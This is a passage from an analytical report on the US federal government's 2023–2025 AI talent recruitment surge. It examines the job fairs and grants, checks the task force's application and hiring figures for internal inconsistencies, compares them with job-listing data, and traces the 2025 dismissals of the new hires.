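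The grants most closely related to recruitment were small. In 2024, the joint fund set aside $2.25 million, about 2% of the announced total, for "technical pathways to public service". The largest of these grants was $550,000 for early-career jobs in state and local government. The Tech Talent Project received $200,000, and $250,000 went toward expanding an AI policy fellowship.

Some commitments with no stated dollar amount were more likely to help federal agencies soon. The NobleReach Foundation, a member of the Tech to Gov coalition, was about to place its first scholars at eight agencies, five of which would focus on AI. The Defense Department planned a pool of AI and science experts whom other agencies could call on to help carry out the order.

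Universities mainly promised teaching and research. Georgetown named five technology policy scholars, Spelman College planned a public policy and technology center, and San José State University agreed to help train city staff in ethical AI. These programs could eventually produce recruits, but few could have done so in the six months before Trump revoked the order.

The list includes no technology companies, even though they employed many of the people the government wanted to recruit. The later Tech Force enlisted such companies.

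### From federal to state and local jobs

One of the fairs' main selling points was job security. In January 2023, Michelle Amante of the Partnership for Public Service, a coalition member, said that technologists might earn less in government but "don't have to worry about getting laid off". At the October 2024 fair, OPM's acting director, Rob Shriver, promised "career stability".

That promise did not hold in 2025, when the new administration froze hiring and thousands of technologists left federal service. The next fair in OPM's contract series was planned for March 20, two months into the freeze, and it is unclear whether it took place. The Volcker Alliance and the Tech Talent Project organized a "Gov to Gov" fair for April 29, aimed at people leaving federal jobs. Employers in the Volcker Alliance's *Gov to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum + Job Fair* included Boston, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania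 and the Texas information technology department.

The nonprofits already knew state employers, since nine states had sent recruiters to the southern fair in 2023. When Tech to Gov returned under its own name in October 2025, it offered only state and local jobs. The invitation in Tech Jobs for Good's *Tech to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum and Job Fair* addressed people affected by "recent federal layoffs" and no longer mentioned layoffs at technology companies. According to Tech Jobs for Good's *National Tech to Gov Virtual Hiring Forum and Job Fair*, the fair on June 18, 2026, was narrower still, with nine state agencies that run digital services or Medicaid, the health insurance program for people on low incomes.

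## Counting applications, hires and departures

Almost everything known about how many people applied during the campaign comes from one table in the April 2024 report to the president. In it, the AI and Tech Talent Task Force gave these increases:

| Route | Change in AI applicants |
|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 2,325% |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 604% |
| US Digital Corps | 176% |
| Agency hiring | About 200% |
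| Total | About 288% |

According to a note, the comparison is with AI applicants from "previous cycles or periods". The task force did not publish the earlier numbers or say which periods it meant, so readers cannot recalculate the percentages.

### What the percentages could mean

The Digital Service's 2,325% increase is the most striking figure. The task force reported that the service drew 3,109 new applicants, including 507 with AI or AI-enabling expertise. It did not say that the percentage was based on those 507. If it was, the service had only about 21 AI applicants in the earlier period, since an increase of 2,325% makes the new number 24.25 times the old one. With a base that small, 50 extra applicants would have been a rise of more than 200%. The base may also have been low because earlier applicants had less reason to mention AI.

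The total of 288% cannot be a simple average. The mean of the three programs' increases is 1,035%, and including the agencies only lowers it to about 826%. A weighted average could be as low as 288% if most of the applicants were in the Digital Corps, which grew least. However, the text of the task force's report gives 288% as the average increase for the tech talent programs in the month after the order, while the table gives it as the total for all four routes, including the agencies.

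According to the text, agency applications for AI and AI-enabling roles from January through March 2024 had "doubled" compared with similar periods in 2022 and 2023. That is a 100% increase, but the table lists about 200%. The most likely explanation is that someone entered the new number as a percentage of the old one in a column meant for the change. Reporters mostly relied on the text, and Federal News Network's *White House looks to add 500 AI experts to federal workforce* reported that applications had "more than doubled". Doubling is the safer figure to quote.

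If the other rows contain the same mistake, correcting it makes little difference to the Digital Service's increase but lowers the Digital Corps' from 176% to 76%. The increase in GSA's own counts is closer to 76%. GSA (2023) reported 1,355 applicants for the Digital Corps class that started that summer, and GSA reported more than 2,000 for the next one, an increase of roughly 50%. But these counts cover all applicants, and the number interested in AI could have grown faster than the rest.

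### Why applications rose

The government does not appear to have published any data linking visits to AI.gov with applications. The task force did not report how many people visited the site or how many applicants came through it. People could also reach the talent programs through the programs' own websites, mailing lists and information sessions. The site's effect on applications is therefore unknown.

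There is better evidence for the effect of the publicity around the order. Within two weeks of the signing, the Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps had more than 2,500 AI-related applications between them. But applicants had little choice about when to apply, so a burst of applications in early November was likely even without a presidential announcement. GSA's *After two years of impact, the U.S. Digital Corps is ready* (2023), posted the day after the signing, announced that Digital Corps applications would open on November 6 and that applications for AI-focused Innovation Fellows would close on November 17.

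The programs had also changed what they offered. The Innovation Fellows were recruiting their first class devoted entirely to AI. Close to 1,000 people had applied for the general 2023 class, according to Federal News Network, and presumably only some of them counted as AI applicants. A call for AI specialists would likely attract more of them than a general one, so the 604% increase partly reflects the switch to an AI-only class. The Digital Corps made a smaller change, adding AI recruiting to its data science track.

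Layoffs explain the slower doubling at agencies well, but they don't explain a jump within two weeks well. In early 2023, open technology jobs attracted about 20 more applicants each than other jobs, according to recruiting-software data in Fortune's *Here's why now is still the best time to snap up tech* (2023). Handshake's *How early tech talent has adapted to Big Tech layoffs*, based on the company's student job board, shows that internet and software companies' share of technology majors' applications fell from over 40% in November 2021 to 25% in September 2023. Government employers' share more than doubled between 2021 and 2023. Federal Times' *Forget Silicon Valley. Class of 2024 wants to work for Uncle Sam* (2024) also reported that the number of applications these students sent to government doubled between 2022 and 2023.

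Handshake's figures cover people early in their careers, and its government employers are not necessarily federal. Still, they show that interest in government jobs doubled before the campaign could have had much effect. The task force's comparison also went back to early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when fewer people had AI experience to put on a résumé. Agencies would probably have seen a substantial rise in applications even without the order.

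The Digital Corps was growing before the order as well. It had over 1,000 applicants for its first class in 2022, so the 1,355 in 2023 may have been up to a third more. The order and the new AI positions probably account for much of the sudden interest in the fellowships, but the published numbers don't show how much each contributed.

### From applicants to hires

The task force's table also listed hires, both completed and planned:

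| Route | Hired October 30, 2023, to March 31, 2024 | Planned April to August 2024 | Planned September 2024 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | To be determined |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | To be determined |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | To be determined |
| Agency hiring | Over 150 | – | Over 500 |
| Total | Over 172 | Over 72 | Over 500 |

The Digital Service had by far the largest percentage increase in applicants and planned the fewest AI hires, at eight. If it made all eight, it hired about one in 63 of its 507 AI applicants. It was recruiting more widely, and the task force credited it with 23 new technologists, but the table lists only one as an AI or AI-enabling hire.

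The Digital Corps expanded as interest grew. It took 48 of 1,355 applicants in 2023 and 70 of more than 2,000 in 2024, an acceptance rate of about 3.5% in both years. Agencies have to host fellows and pay for them, so when a program turns away 96% of applicants, the number of places matters more than the number of people who apply.

Both fellowships fell slightly short of their plans. The Digital Corps had expected 80 fellows, 52 of them in AI or AI-enabling roles. It had 70, and GSA announced that "more than 40" of them would focus on AI-related projects. The AI class of Innovation Fellows had 11 members instead of the planned 13, according to GSA's *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*.

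The other 21 Innovation Fellows in the table almost certainly did not apply because of the campaign. Their number matches the general class that GSA announced in *New cohorts of Presidential Innovation Fellows will focus on high-impact priorities, AI*. Applications for that class were due to open on May 15, 2023, more than five months before the order. GSA (2024) later described these fellows as "already supporting AI projects", which is a reason to count them as AI staff but not evidence that the surge recruited them.

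### Following the total

The task force wrote that agencies had hired over 150 people and that the talent programs were "on track to bring in 94 by the summer". The 94 includes the 22 people the programs had already hired and the 72 they still planned to hire. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* correctly describes it as a total from the previous fall to the end of summer. Adding 94 to the 172 hires in the table would count 22 people twice. The correct sum is 172 plus 72, or 244, which excludes any agency hires between April and August, for which the task force gave no plan.

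The White House's January fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), described the surge and directed readers to ai.gov/apply but gave no number of hires. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), also from the White House, reported over 200 hires by July 26. The White House reported over 250 at the order's first anniversary in October.

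These totals suggest that hiring slowed sharply. The surge brought in about 172 people in its first five months, or 34 a month. If the October total was close to 250, the surge added only about 80 more in the next seven months, or 11 a month. The 11 AI Innovation Fellows, the 40 or so Digital Corps fellows working on AI, and the more than 30 members of the Homeland Security AI Corps would account for all of those, leaving no hires for the rest of the government.

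Agencies probably did not stop hiring altogether. "Over 250" may have been rounded down, and some AI Corps members may have joined before April. The early figure may also have been too high, because agencies reported their own hires and decided afterward which ones to count.

Descriptions of the hires also became more impressive over time. The task force counted people in "AI and AI-enabling roles", a category that included lawyers and recruiters. By October, the White House was calling them "AI practitioners", and later press accounts called them AI experts.

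Denise Zheng, the chief AI officer at Accenture Federal Services, a government contractor, told Government Executive that 200 hires was impressive given the competition from companies and universities. Pat Tamburrino of the NobleReach Foundation, a former personnel chief at the Defense Department, thought making future hiring easier, as the task force and OPM had done, mattered more than the number of hires.

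### The plan for 500 more

Agencies planned to hire over 500 more people by the end of September 2025. The 250 hires reported in October 2024 don't show progress toward that number, because they were counted from October 2023, while the table's period for the 500 began in September 2024. To meet the plan, agencies would have needed about 38 hires a month for 13 months, compared with an average of about 21 a month in the campaign's first year. Trump revoked the order and froze hiring less than five months into that period.

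Even 500 would not have been enough, since agencies told the task force they needed over 350 more people to meet current needs. Money was one obstacle, so the task force asked Congress to fund AI hiring and pointed to requests in the president's 2025 budget, including $20 million for AI and technology staff at the Digital Service and $8 million for digital teams at 11 agencies.

New staff might also have lacked the tools for their work. In a task force survey of 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, about half said they did not have the data, software or computing resources to build, test or audit AI. The sample was small, and the task force did not explain how it chose the respondents.

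The 500 did not include the Defense Department, which planned to hire over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff "by FY24" and over 9,000 "by FY25". Federal News Network took these as separate totals for each year, but the wording could also mean that the 9,000 included the 2,500. Either way, Defense planned to hire many times more people than all the other agencies combined. It may have needed that many, or it may have applied the broad definition more freely.

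It is less clear whether the totals of actual hires left Defense out. The note about the exclusion applies only to the 500. In July, the White House said that the surge's 200 hires served both national security and other missions, and two of the AI Innovation Fellows went to Defense. But if Defense had hired close to 2,500 people and the White House had counted them, the October total would have been far above 250. Either the total omitted most of the department's own hires, or the department was far behind its plan.

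### Checking the count against job listings

Job listings offer a check that does not depend on agencies' reports of their own hires. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) draws on USAJOBS listings from January 2016 to March 10, 2026, in seven job series where AI specialists were likely to work. Its author used a language model to draft a list of technical keywords, edited the list, and filtered out nontechnical jobs and routine IT work. That left more than 56,000 technical listings, of which just over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI.

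The number of AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of technical listings. Brookings described this 73% increase as nearly doubling and attributed it to the surge. The surge probably contributed, but 2021 was two years before the order, and generative AI became far more prominent in between. Without comparing 2023 with 2024, it is hard to tell how much of the growth the order caused.

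The listings make a total of about 250 hires in a year believable but cannot confirm it, because one listing may fill several jobs or none. The seven series also leave out lawyers and many other AI-enabling staff, and the fellowships took applications through their own systems. About 33% of the AI listings used expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical listings. The 33% is close to the task force's figure of 30% for direct hire, and the gap between the two groups of listings suggests that agencies used faster methods more often for AI jobs.

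Brookings found only 160 listings between the start of 2025 and March 2026 for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, or about 11 a month, down from an average of 26 or 27 a month in 2024. Federal hiring fell overall during this period, so the decline was not limited to AI jobs.

### The 2025 dismissals

Many of the people hired in the surge did not stay long. Former federal officials told TIME that the Trump administration quickly pushed out most of the more than 200 AI experts Biden officials had recruited (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*). Many lost their jobs when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires. Others lost theirs when DOGE took over the US Digital Service and when Musk closed 18F, a GSA office that built digital services for other agencies.

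The surge's hires were easier to dismiss because they were new. Federal employees have less job protection during their initial probationary period, which can last up to three years depending on the agency. DOGE also dismissed people on fixed terms. The campaign had used fellowships and temporary appointments to hire quickly, and those hires had less protection when the administration changed.

Angelica Quirarte, who had run Tech to Gov before joining the Biden administration as a recruiter in early 2024, gave the most specific estimate. She told Bennett that she had helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year and estimated that about 10% were still in the federal government, which would be around 25 people.

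Quirarte was in a good position to know many of the hires, but the article does not explain how she arrived at the estimate. She resigned in mid-February, 23 days into the new administration, so she must have learned of later departures from outside. Her figure also does not show how many people the administration dismissed. Some resigned, as she did, and some may have reached the end of their terms. The 21 Innovation Fellows who started in March 2024 had one-year appointments, which, unless extended, would have ended before the article appeared in late April.

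The White House and OMB did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. Neither the article nor the later Brookings study gives an official count of departures. In April 2026, Brookings still considered it "unclear" how much of the new AI talent the government had lost because recent hires were easier to remove. The former officials' claim that most had gone is plausible, given how many technology offices DOGE cut, but the 10% figure is one person's estimate.

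*A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) warned about plans in early 2025 to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and housed the government's AI Safety Institute. The 497 were all of NIST's probationary staff, including people working on semiconductor subsidies, though the paper later refers to "500 AI experts". They were not necessarily surge hires, and the number is close to the surge's target of 500 only by coincidence.

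Former officials told TIME that the dismissals wasted public money because agencies were soon looking for the same skills again. On April 3, 2025, OMB told agencies to recruit people experienced in designing and deploying AI systems. Deirdre Mulligan, who had left the White House by then, expected many technologists to "think twice" about working for the government. At least one route into government survived, as GSA launched a new class of Innovation Fellows in 2026.
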